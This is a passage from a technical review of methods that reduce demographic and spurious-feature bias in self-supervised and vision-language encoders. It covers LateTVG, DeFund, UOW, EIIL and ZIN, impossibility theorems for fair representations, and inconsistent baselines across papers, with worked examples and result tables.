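Distances along each direction are proportional to the square root of its strength. With $\rho=10$, $w_b=4$, $w_y=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the strengths are 12.5 for gender and 6.5 for hair colour, so men and women lie about 1.4 times as far apart as blond and non-blond people, even though all groups are the same size. A linear classifier can still separate hair colours if its labelled data include enough of all four groups, because the groups sit at the corners of a rectangle. The larger gender distance becomes a problem if blond men are scarce in the labelled data, or if the encoder can represent only the strongest directions.

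Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the connections in real data by training linear classifiers on CLIP features to distinguish pairs of groups, then counting the classifiers' errors on augmented images. On CelebA, the error rate was 10.4% for groups that shared gender but not hair colour, and 3.7% for groups that shared hair colour but not gender. The order was the same on three other datasets. This fits the theory, but hair colour may just be harder to recognise than gender, even in unaltered photographs. Comparing these error rates with those on unaltered photographs would show whether that explains the difference.

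Balancing the groups before self-supervised training didn't reliably help, even with true group labels. Showing the encoder the small groups more often raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with misleading coloured lines.

Hamidieh and colleagues therefore change the network instead of the data. Their method, LateTVG, copies the encoder and sets the smallest weights in the copy's last few layers to zero. One view of each image passes through the full encoder and the other through the pruned copy. Training pulls the two outputs together, so the encoder learns features that remain after pruning. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect that pruning mainly makes the copy lose what it learned about rare examples, which then have a higher loss and more influence on training.

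The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The MetaShift images here show cats and dogs, and the bias attribute is whether the background is indoor or outdoor. The last column is for an ordinary SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet instead of on the dataset.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, average of five best settings | SimSiam from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
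| Coloured digits | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | not reported |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 79.3 |

The results for the best setting need caution because the average accuracy reported on MetaShift (70.1%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (79.6%), which is impossible for a single model. The figures for coloured digits and Waterbirds have the same problem. The column for the five best settings is more plausible, and it still shows LateTVG improving on SimSiam in four of five cases. On Waterbirds, however, LateTVG is barely better than guessing between two classes. The ordinary ImageNet encoder does much better on that dataset, so a developer may gain more from a larger and more varied training set than from LateTVG.

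LateTVG trains the encoder without task labels or group labels. But Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the final classifiers to data with the same number of examples from each group, and building such a dataset requires group labels. In a separate test on MetaShift, LateTVG kept its advantage with less balanced data, except when the minority groups were extremely rare.

### Steering the encoder with a small labelled set

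In 2022, Chai and Wang, in *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics*, adapted max-min fairness to contrastive learning. One could simply give more weight to views with a high contrastive loss, but a high loss may only mean that a view has many false negatives. Chai and Wang instead use a smaller set with task labels and no sensitive labels to find out what the encoder handles badly. They first train the encoder on this labelled set. Each later step then works as follows:

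1. Draw $n$ unlabelled images, augment each one twice, and compute the InfoNCE loss of every view.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to the labelled set.
3. Compute $L_{\text{top}}$, the average loss of the $k$ labelled examples that the classifier handles worst.
4. Compute the gradient $G$ of $L_{\text{top}}$ and the gradient $g_i$ of each view's contrastive loss, both with respect to the encoder's parameters.
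5. Give each view the weight
$$v_i=2n\,\frac{\max(G\cdot g_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(G\cdot g_j,0)},$$
or zero if no product is positive.
6. Update the encoder on the weighted contrastive loss.

The inner product indicates whether learning from a view would also help the worst-classified labelled examples. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_i$ changes $L_{\text{top}}$ by about $-\eta\,G\cdot g_i$. If the product is negative, the step would raise $L_{\text{top}}$, so the method ignores that view for now.

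Take an encoder with only two parameters, four views, and $G=(2,1)$:

| View | Contrastive gradient $g_i$ | Product $G\cdot g_i$ | Weight $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.00 |
| B | (2, −2) | 2 | 1.33 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |

An ordinary step, which averages the four gradients, lowers $L_{\text{top}}$ by about $1.25\eta$, while the weighted step lowers it by about $2.33\eta$. If blond men are among the worst-classified labelled examples, the method will give more weight to unlabelled photographs that help it classify blond men, even though it uses no gender labels.

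Chai and Wang prove that $L_{\text{top}}$ falls steadily until it converges if its gradient does not change too abruptly, the contrastive gradients are bounded, and the learning rates of the encoder and the classifier are small enough. The first condition is questionable because the gradient can jump when one example replaces another among the worst $k$. The theorem also does not cover the loss on new people.

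The experiments used 64% of each dataset as unlabelled training data, 16% as the labelled set and 20% for testing. The method therefore still uses labels, and on CelebA the labelled set contains about 32,000 photographs.

The table gives the equalized-odds gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The contrastive baseline has no fairness component. ARL, the adversarial reweighting method of Lahoti and colleagues, acts only on the final classifier here. TAC is a supervised fairness method that uses task labels and the correct sensitive labels for all the training data.

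| Dataset, task and sensitive attribute | Contrastive baseline | ARL | Chai and Wang | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractiveness, gender | 20.64 | 16.83 | 16.17 | 10.23 |
| CelebA, gender, age | 14.43 | 12.59 | 10.82 | 5.27 |
| Adult, income, gender | 22.82 | 18.25 | 17.63 | 8.23 |
| Adult, income, race | 22.30 | 16.43 | 16.46 | 9.14 |
| COMPAS, reoffending, sex | 20.63 | 15.37 | 13.34 | 5.03 |
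| COMPAS, reoffending, race | 38.34 | 29.46 | 24.43 | 4.73 |

The method achieves 36% to 47% of the reduction that TAC achieves, and its accuracy is at most 1.5 points lower than the contrastive baseline's. Its advantage over ARL is small on Adult and for attractiveness on CelebA, where the differences are well within the variation between runs. The advantage is larger on COMPAS.

TAC's lead depends on having labels for the right attribute. When Chai and Wang trained it with labels for a different attribute, its gap was larger than their method's in all six cases. On COMPAS, for example, TAC trained with sex labels had a racial gap of 29.72 points, compared with 24.43 for their method, which uses no sensitive labels. This supports using unsupervised methods when developers don't know which attribute will matter. However, examples with wrong task labels in the small set could easily end up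 among the worst $k$ and harm the encoder's training. Chai and Wang leave robustness to such noise for future work.

### Training a biased encoder on purpose

Park and colleagues, who later published their work at the CVPR conference in 2024, use a second encoder to find bias-conflicting examples. They noticed that networks trained on more strongly biased data use fewer independent directions in their representations. To measure this, they put the representations of a batch in a matrix $Z$, compute its singular values, and divide them by their sum to get shares $\bar\sigma_i$. The **effective rank**, in their definition, is the entropy of these shares:

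$$-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i.$$

Four equal shares give 1.39. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.17, because almost all the variation lies along one direction.

To make an encoder more biased, Park and colleagues push its effective rank down. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entries $i$ and $j$ of the representation across a batch, they add the term

$$-\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

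to the training loss. Minimising it makes the entries redundant, so the representation has room for fewer properties. In their experiments, the properties that remained were mostly the bias attributes. The term needs no labels.

DeFund trains two encoders with SimCLR on the same unlabelled images and adds the rank term to only one, the biased encoder. The second stage needs task labels and closely resembles Just Train Twice (JTT). It trains a linear classifier on the biased encoder's output, then gives the examples that classifier gets wrong more weight when training another classifier on the main encoder's output. This stage doesn't change the main encoder, so this form of DeFund does not address leakage.

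The table shows percentage accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. The method in the third column skips the biased encoder and gives more weight to the main encoder's own errors.

| Task and bias attribute | SimCLR | SimCLR, own errors weighted | DeFund | JTT (task labels throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, gender, age | 36.4 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| UTKFace, race, gender | 56.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
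| CelebA, heavy makeup, gender | 46.9 | 50.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |

The biased encoder improved bias-conflicting accuracy by 5 to 8 points over simple reweighting, and unbiased accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points. On the first task, it raised the share of bias-conflicting examples that were caught from 45% to 76%, while about two thirds of the selected examples were bias-conflicting in either case. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Park and colleagues chose the models with the highest bias-conflicting accuracy on the test data.

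DeFund looks better when task labels are scarce. In another experiment on heavy makeup, only 10% of the CelebA training images had task labels. Park and colleagues used the other 90% to train the encoders, then fine-tuned the whole main network, not just its last layer. Bias-conflicting accuracy was 60.5% for DeFund and 51.5% for JTT, which could use only the labelled images. LNL reached 55.7%, even though it also had bias labels for those images.

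The rank term also outperforms Learning from Failure on the digits with two background colours. A version that Park and colleagues trained with task labels averaged 73.6% accuracy over the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours, compared with 52.0% for Learning from Failure. However, Park and colleagues' version was only 18.3% accurate when both colours were misleading.

### Contrasting people within the same group

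With sensitive labels, a small change to InfoNCE makes it compare each woman only with other women and each man only with other men. Encoding gender can't help distinguish people of the same gender, so its benefit drops from 0.69 in the earlier calculation to zero. This idea underlies conditional contrastive learning and the self-supervised version of FSCL, a fair contrastive method whose main version also uses task labels. DualFair and SoFCLR need sensitive labels too, although SoFCLR needs them for only part of the data.

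*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. Its method, UOW, pulls the views of each image together while pushing the representations of every group towards the same fixed distribution, such as an even spread over a sphere. If every group reaches that distribution exactly, the representation is independent of the bias attribute, and the total variation bound guarantees parity for any classifier built on it.

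The experiments compared UOW with a version that ignores groups and spreads out the whole dataset, and with a self-supervised adaptation of EnD. The CelebA task was to predict attractiveness, with gender as the bias attribute. All figures are in per cent, and "gap" means the equalized-odds gap.

| Method | Labels used to train the encoder | CelebA gap | CelebA accuracy | Waterbirds gap | Waterbirds accuracy |
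|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for the whole dataset | None | 31.4 | 80.1 | 52.6 | 73.4 |
| FSCL, self-supervised | Bias | 20.4 | 80.4 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
| EnD, self-supervised | Bias | 6.0 | 63.8 | 26.2 | 71.1 |
| UOW | Bias | 6.5 | 75.7 | 8.1 | 78.3 |
| FSCL, supervised | Bias and task | 16.6 | 82.5 | 34.3 | 79.4 |

On Waterbirds, UOW improves both fairness and accuracy. On CelebA, it lowers accuracy by more than four points. The EnD version's low gap is less impressive than it looks. In recognising big noses, it had a gap of 0.1 and an accuracy of 78.8% in every run, which suggests that it nearly always answered "no", whatever the person's gender.

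Even with a bias label for every training image, the learned representations are not fully independent of the bias. On coloured digits with two background colours, a simple classifier recovered the colour from UOW's representations with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the group condition, the classifier recovered the colour perfectly.

Training for longer can also undo the benefit. Nicollier and colleagues trained a UOW encoder on CelebA from scratch, and after 49 epochs it had a gap of 3.2 points and an accuracy of 72.0%. By epoch 200, accuracy had risen to 75.8%, but the gap was 31.7 points, about as large as without any debiasing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the less fair encoder. The gap may have grown because the loss acts on the output of a small extra network, which developers usually discard after training, and not on the layer that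 later classifiers use.

### Using the identity of each person

Medical and behavioural data often include several recordings of the same person, even where nobody recorded gender or race. *FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2026) uses these repeated recordings to align different kinds of data, such as the sound and images of a video. One version pulls together the representations of a single person's recordings. Another also pulls together the representations of different people, which tends to move the averages of men and women closer without identifying either group. Two further versions use task labels, but none of the versions needs sensitive labels for training.

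On D-Vlog, a set of 961 video diaries from people with and without depression, the version that aligns different people improved the equal-opportunity ratio between the genders from 3.13 to 1.19, where 1 is ideal. Accuracy rose from 57% to 59%. But 58% of the videos come from depressed people, so always predicting "depressed" would be about as accurate, and a classifier that has learned so little can easily be fair. On a much larger set of chest X-rays, with race as the sensitive attribute, all four versions had almost the same overall fairness score as the method they modify.

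That overall score is unreliable when disparities are very large. Cheong and colleagues average how far four fairness ratios lie from 1, subtract the average from 1, and take the absolute value. An average deviation of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2, but a worse deviation of 1.5 gives a higher score of 0.5. On D-Vlog, this makes one competing method look fairer than another that has smaller disparities, so the individual ratios are more informative.

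### Encoders trained on images and captions

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of pairs of altered images. As *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* explains, one encoder processes the images, another processes the text, and contrastive training aligns their outputs.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives an example of how CLIP absorbs social bias. If many captions insult the women in the pictures, the model learns to associate women with insults. Captions act as loose labels, since they often mention hair colour, occupation and gender but weren't written for a particular task.

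CLIP's features can still support accurate classifiers for small groups. Hamidieh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to them on group-balanced data and got worst-group accuracies of 87.2% on CelebA and 81.1% on Waterbirds, both higher than with LateTVG. However, the features may still contain information about gender and background.

Since CLIP represents words and images in the same space, words can take the place of labelled images. Let $t_m$ and $t_w$ be the representations of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and let $d=t_m-t_w$. A developer can remove this direction from the representation $t$ of a search query such as "a photo of a doctor":

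$$t'=t-\frac{t\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d.$$

With the new query, images no longer rank higher for lying along that direction. The method needs no labelled photographs, but the developer has to name gender first, so it can't correct a bias that nobody has thought of. It also leaves the image representations unchanged, so any gender information in them remains.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) compares several methods of this kind. Projection removes biased directions from text representations without additional data or training. SANER erases attribute information only from texts that don't specify the attribute, so it needs some way to recognise words that do. The paper's own method, DebiasLens, trains without attribute labels and performs about as well as the best existing methods, but needs such labels afterwards for probing.

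Images labelled with sensitive attributes don't always help with debiasing. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares methods that need such images with methods that don't. Those that need them did poorly on datasets that show whole people in varied scenes, such as FACET and Flickr30K. To work reliably, they would need labelled images from many different settings, which are hard to collect. Methods that don't need labelled images can draw on what CLIP has already learned from a much wider range of pictures.

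## What unlabelled data cannot identify

An algorithm that removes a bias without labels for it needs another way to distinguish the bias from the property the model is supposed to use. Inputs and task labels alone generally don't contain that information. This is the main theoretical objection to unsupervised debiasing, and the methods described so far get around it by making assumptions about the bias.

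### Two features that fit equally well

Suppose every input has two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$. Both match the task label in 90% of examples, only $a$ matches it in 5%, and only $b$ matches it in the other 5%. The two classes are the same size, and these shares hold within each class.

Swapping the names $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the data, so an algorithm that sees only the features and the labels learns the same model whether $a$ is a digit's shape and $b$ its colour or the other way round. If the developer wants a model that recognises shapes, this model can be right in only one of the two cases.

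Training accuracy doesn't help to choose between the features, because a classifier that follows $a$ and one that follows $b$ are both 95% accurate. If $b$ is the bias, the first classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 94.7%, since $a$ is right for 90 of every 95 examples where $b$ matches the label. The second has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it is wrong whenever $b$ doesn't match. An algorithm could instead follow $a$ with probability $q$ whenever the features disagree. Its accuracy on bias-conflicting examples is then $q$ if $b$ is the bias and $1-q$ if $a$ is. These add up to 1, so no algorithm can guarantee a worst-group accuracy above 50% in both cases, however much data it has.

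The problem doesn't depend on perfect symmetry. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which $a$ matches the label 75% of the time and $b$ 85% of the time. The data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two hospitals or two years. The table shows two processes that could have produced these data, with the share of examples in which each feature matches the label.

| Process | $a$, first environment | $a$, second environment | $b$, first environment | $b$, second environment |
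|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label depends on $a$ | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| The label depends on $b$ | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

When the environments are pooled without labels, the two processes produce identical data: both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only $a$ in 11.25%, only $b$ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can see which feature has a stable relation to the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this information to look for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment.

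Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the unwanted features are related to the label, some other process generates the same data but makes at least one of those features a legitimate cause of the label. This resembles the theorem that unlabelled data can't distinguish disentangled factors from entangled ones, but here even the task labels don't help.

### Inferring environments from a biased model

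Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct the missing environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually an ordinary network.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two environments. Choose these probabilities to maximise
$$\left\|\nabla_w\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\|_{w=1}.$$
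3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

The number $w$ rescales the reference model's output. A large gradient means rescaling would change the loss a lot, so the model is far too confident or not confident enough in that environment. The second step therefore looks for the split on which the reference model is least consistent.

In the first example, a reference model that relies on $b$ leads to one environment where $b$ always matches the label and another where it never does. Feature $a$ matches the label in 94.7% of cases in the first environment and 100% in the second, so the new model learns to prefer $a$. If the reference model relies on $a$ instead, the new model learns to prefer $b$. The paper's guarantee applies only when the reference model relies entirely on the unwanted feature.

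Creager and colleagues tested how much this matters on digits with two classes and two colours. Colour matched the label in 85% of the training images on average, but in only 10% of the test images. They also flipped some of the labels at random to make shape less reliable. With 25% of labels flipped, the ordinary network relied on colour and reached 13.8% accuracy on the test set, while EIIL reached 68.4%. IRM with the original environments reached 65.5%, and a perfect shape classifier would reach 75%. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor, so the ordinary network did well and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model that used only colour, so the reference model caused the failure.

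Lin and colleagues compared several methods on the same kind of digits and on a version in which the label follows the colour and shape is the unreliable shortcut. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environments known | Shape is the right feature | Colour is the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
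| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each method without environment labels does well on one version and badly on the other. Learning from Failure did much better on the coloured digits in its own paper. A likely reason for its failure here is that a quarter of the images have flipped labels, which contradict the digit's shape.

These datasets are deliberately difficult, but on real ones EIIL's assumption can be accurate enough to help. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true labels. It placed most of the bias-conflicting images in the same inferred environment. The method worked better when the reference model had not finished training, which is consistent with networks learning backgrounds first. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for Group DRO,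 but Creager and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings.

### What side information has to satisfy

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers environments from an additional variable $c$, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. A function $\rho(c)$ divides the examples among $K$ environments, and training solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

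Here $R(\omega,\Phi)$ is the loss of a classifier $\omega$ on the representation $\Phi$, and $R_k$ is the same loss on only the examples in environment $k$. Each $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much a specialised classifier improves on the shared one. If $\Phi$ contains only stable features, specialising doesn't help and the penalty is zero.

Let $H(y\mid x)$ be the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts $y$ from $x$. ZIN can identify the right features $x_v$ under two conditions:

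- For every function $\rho$, $H(y\mid x_v,\rho(c))=H(y\mid x_v)$. Once the right features are known, the side information says nothing more about the label.
- For every unwanted feature $x_s$, some function $\rho$ makes $H(y\mid x_s,\rho(c))$ smaller than $H(y\mid x_s)$ by at least a fixed amount. The side information reveals that the feature's relation to the label changes.

In the table of two processes, suppose that the label depends on $a$ and that $c$ is the true environment. Knowing the environment leaves the lowest loss for $a$ at 0.562 but reduces the loss for $b$ from 0.423 to 0.413. Both conditions hold, but the reduction for $b$ is so small that the penalty needs a large weight $\lambda$.

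Lin and colleagues prove that the conditions are also necessary under similar technical assumptions. ZIN leaves out some of the right features if the first condition fails, and keeps an unwanted one if the second fails. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) derives a similar requirement, called falsity exposure. If an unwanted correlation is the same in all inferred groups, a model can keep using it. These results apply to idealised learners, and Lin and colleagues have no guarantee for general nonlinear networks.

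The first condition also explains the risk in EIIL. If an algorithm can use each example's label to choose its environment, it can put all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other. The environment then determines the label, so even the right features look unstable.

Side information helped on CelebA, where Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in data that linked smiling to gender. The lowest test accuracy was 47.58% for an ordinary network, 50.48% for EIIL and 75.03% for IRM with gender labels. ZIN reached 47.62% with one additional attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. The improvement still required human labels for these attributes, which include youth and eyeglasses. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is probably partly an effect of smiling, so it probably violates the first condition.

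The same condition failed more mildly in a test with satellite data, where models trained on other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.06% with location as side information but only 62.50% with climate, because climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.79% without side information, and an ordinary network reached 58.31%.

### What each tie-breaker assumes

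| What decides between the features | What it assumes | When it points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | The network learns the bias before the target | The target is the easier feature |
| Group size | Rare examples are the ones that suffer from the bias | Rare examples are mislabelled or merely odd, or the disadvantaged group is large |
| Architecture | The network's structure separates the bias from other properties | The structure separates the target more clearly than the bias |
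| Side information | It changes the bias but adds nothing about the label | It is a cause or an effect of the label |
| A few bias labels | They cover the right attribute and a representative sample | The developer names the wrong attribute, or people who disclose it differ from those who don't |

Very small groups are also hard to identify because their members can share irrelevant properties by chance. Suppose ten images form a group, and half of all images have some irrelevant property. The chance that all ten have it is one in 1,024, so among 1,000 unrelated properties like this, about one will seem to define the group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns of this risk for SpRAy, which infers groups by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced a model. SpRAy's group labels were considerably less accurate on harder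 datasets than on a simple one made of squares.

Bias labels resolve the tie most directly, and very few can be enough to identify the bias. In the first example, a correct bias label distinguishes $a$ from $b$ whenever the two features disagree, which happens in 10% of the data. If 29 randomly chosen data points are labelled, the chance that the features disagree on at least one is $1-0.9^{29}\approx95\%$. This calculation assumes perfect labels and only two candidate features. A photograph has many more candidates, and *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that identifying shortcut features accurately takes both domain knowledge and tools for interpreting the model.

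### Sensitive attributes that don't behave like shortcuts

These tie-breakers work better for backgrounds and colours than for gender or race. A sensitive attribute can divide the data into equal halves, be hard to learn and have no connection with errors. For instance, a model that perfectly predicts past hiring decisions makes no errors, so reweighting its errors has no effect, even if the decisions were prejudiced.

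A method can also remove a background cue but leave a gender cue in place. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 portraits, the background matches the task label in 950 and gender matches it in 700, with no relation between the two cues within a class. A network that relies on the background misclassifies 50 images. Gender matches the label in 35 of them, the same 70% as in the other images. If the developer includes each of the 50 misclassified images 19 times in the training set for a second network, the background no longer predicts the label, but gender still matches it 70% of the time. The second network is then more likely to rely on gender. Learning from Failure may have switched from one background colour to the other for a similar reason.

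The opposite mistake is to remove information that the task needs. An algorithm that treats the target as the bias will do this, and so can one that picks the right attribute. In the first example, $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time, so a representation that hides $b$ completely must also hide most of $a$. By Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, no classifier on such a representation can be more than 55% accurate on the training distribution, although a classifier that uses only $a$ reaches 95%. Zhao and colleagues describe this overlap in real networks, where features meant to represent the bias also retain information about the class. D2CP therefore filters both its bias branch and its task branch.

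### Parity for a guessed attribute

A developer who has gender in mind can train a model to guess it and then enforce parity between the guessed groups. This can leave a gap between the true groups, as in the example with four types of people. The proof in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* uses two groups of equal size, $s=1$ and $s=0$, and a score $x$ between 0 and 1 that is spread evenly within each of the ranges below.

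| Score $x$ | Share of people with $s=1$ | Share of people with $s=0$ | Best guess of $s$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 1 | $x+0.3$ |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 0 | $x-0.2$ |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | 0 | $x-0.2$ |

The guess is right for 90% of people. After the correction, scores in both guessed groups are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so parity between the guessed groups is exact. But if an employer accepts the half of applicants with corrected scores above 0.55, 60% of people with $s=1$ get in and 40% of those with $s=0$. Accepting the top half by the original score would have let in 20% of people with $s=1$ and 80% of those with $s=0$. The correction reduces the gap from 60 points to 20 but reverses its direction.

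Parity can also be lost if a developer computes a fair correction for the true groups and then applies it using guessed group membership. In the paper's second example, 25% of one group and 50% of the other end up with a score of at least 0.625.

The correction in the table fails because the guess makes its mistakes on particular people. Everyone with $s=1$ whom it misplaces has a high score and gets accepted, compared with half of those it places correctly. If misplaced people were accepted as often as the rest of their true group, the two gaps would be proportional:

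$$\text{gap between guessed groups}=\big[P(s=1\mid\hat s=1)-P(s=1\mid\hat s=0)\big]\times\text{true gap}.$$

Proxies are useful when their errors are unrelated to the decision. If the groups are equally large and the proxy is right for 90% of each, the measured gap is then 0.8 times the true gap, so a true gap of 20 points would look like 16. More importantly, a measured gap of zero would mean a true gap of zero. Unrelated errors are a strong assumption, because the features that make someone look like a member of the other group may also affect the decision. Without this assumption, a weak proxy can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

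Probabilities are better than hard guesses. If decisions depend only on $x$, the true parity gap is

$$P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)=\mathbb E\big[\hat y(x)\,\Delta(x)\big],$$

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{P(s=1)}-\frac{P(s=0\mid x)}{P(s=0)}.$$

In the table, $\Delta$ is 2, −2 and −2/3 in the three ranges. Accepted people from the first range make up 20% of the population, and those from the third make up 30%. Weighting $\Delta$ by these shares gives $0.2\times2-0.3\times\tfrac23=0.2$, the true gap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* builds its method, FAUST, on $\Delta$. On simulated data, FAUST aligned the two groups' scores, while a correction based on hard guesses did not. But estimating $P(s=1\mid x)$ requires sensitive labels for at least some people.

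Using those labels to guess the rest creates further risks. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, warn that race can distort a guess of gender if the model doesn't separate the two. A system that both guesses the attribute and makes the decisions can also reduce its fairness penalty by changing the guesses instead of the decisions. They therefore keep the fairness penalty from influencing the part of their network that guesses demographics.

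### No guarantee for every task

Knowing every sensitive label doesn't solve all of these problems. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, assume two non-empty groups whose members are known. They call a representation adversarially fair if every classifier built on it is fair, including one designed to discriminate. Their results depend on what may change between uses of the representation.

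If the population can change, every classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer violates demographic parity almost completely in some population. Suppose a representation has a single yes-or-no entry, which is "yes" for half of each group. A classifier that returns this entry satisfies parity. But if all applicants from the first group come from its "yes" half and all applicants from the second come from its "no" half, the parity gap is 100 percentage points. Only a constant representation guarantees parity under every such change.

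This doesn't contradict the total variation bound, which applies to the population in which the distance was measured. If that population is known and stays the same, Lechner and colleagues agree that adversarial fairness for parity is possible. Realistic changes in the population will also do less damage than the extreme one in the proof. For example, if the "yes" share rises from 50% to 60% among one group's applicants and falls to 45% among the other's, the gap is 15 points.

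Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it depends on the true answers. The main theorem considers two different tasks in the same population, where the share of positive answers differs between the groups for at least one task. No representation can then do all of the following:

- make every classifier satisfy equalized odds for the first task
- make every classifier satisfy it for the second
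- allow perfect accuracy on both tasks.

Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other repay their loans. Half of each group is suited to a certain job, and suitability has nothing to do with repayment. If the representation allows a perfect repayment classifier, an employer could use that classifier to choose staff, and would then accept 60% of the suitable people in one group and 30% in the other. The theorem also needs an exception, which the paper doesn't state, for cases where the second task is the exact reverse of the first. In those cases, a representation consisting only of the first task's answer meets all three requirements.

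An employer who wants good staff wouldn't use a repayment classifier to choose them. A classifier that perfectly predicts suitability satisfies equalized odds, so the theorem rules out a guarantee against misuse but doesn't show that honest reuse will be unfair. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers a weaker guarantee for unknown tasks. It provides approximate fairness by several criteria at once, and exact fairness only when those criteria are compatible.

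Lechner and colleagues also show that nobody can judge a feature's fairness without knowing which other features accompany it. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent fair coins, and let $s=1$ when they differ. The two coins together determine $s$, although each is independent of it. If $z=(c_1,c_2)$, a probe that tests the entries of $z$ one at a time would detect no leakage, while a classifier that uses both entries could have a parity gap of 100 points.

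## How unsupervised methods compare with supervised ones in tests

The theorems about unlabelled data don't establish how often a wrong guess about the bias does damage on real photographs or patient records. That has to be measured in tests, and most published tests come from people who had just invented one of the competing methods. The figures they report for the other methods often differ from paper to paper.

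### Baselines that disagree

Predicting blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, is one of the field's standard tests. Nam and colleagues, who invented Learning from Failure (LfF), and Seo and colleagues, who invented a competing method, both measured unbiased accuracy on it as a percentage.

| Method | Test by LfF's inventors | Test by the rival's inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.25 | 80.42 |
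| LfF | 84.24 | 59.46 |
| Ordinary training, then LfF on the last layer only | not tested | 84.89 |
| Group DRO (true labels) | 85.43 | 91.39 |

Barbano and colleagues also list 84.24% for LfF and 85.43% for Group DRO, but they copied both figures from the first test, so there are only two measurements.

LfF scores 25 points lower in the second test, while the other two methods score higher, so something specific to LfF must have lowered its result. Seo and colleagues blame the published LfF code, which they say freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final classification layer. The algorithm in the LfF paper updates the whole debiased network, so the 59.46% may reflect the code more than the method. This explanation is incomplete, though, because LfF did fine in their other tests. It reached 85.15% on coloured digits, almost the same as in the LfF paper, and slightly beat the ordinary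 network on Waterbirds.

The two papers' results differ by 10 points for the ordinary network and 6 points for Group DRO. Both teams used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with the same learning rate and batch size, but Nam and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and tested on CelebA's official validation split, while Seo and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and tested on the test split. Seo and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.01, which keeps the network's parameters small, and lowered the learning rate during training, neither of which Nam and colleagues mention.

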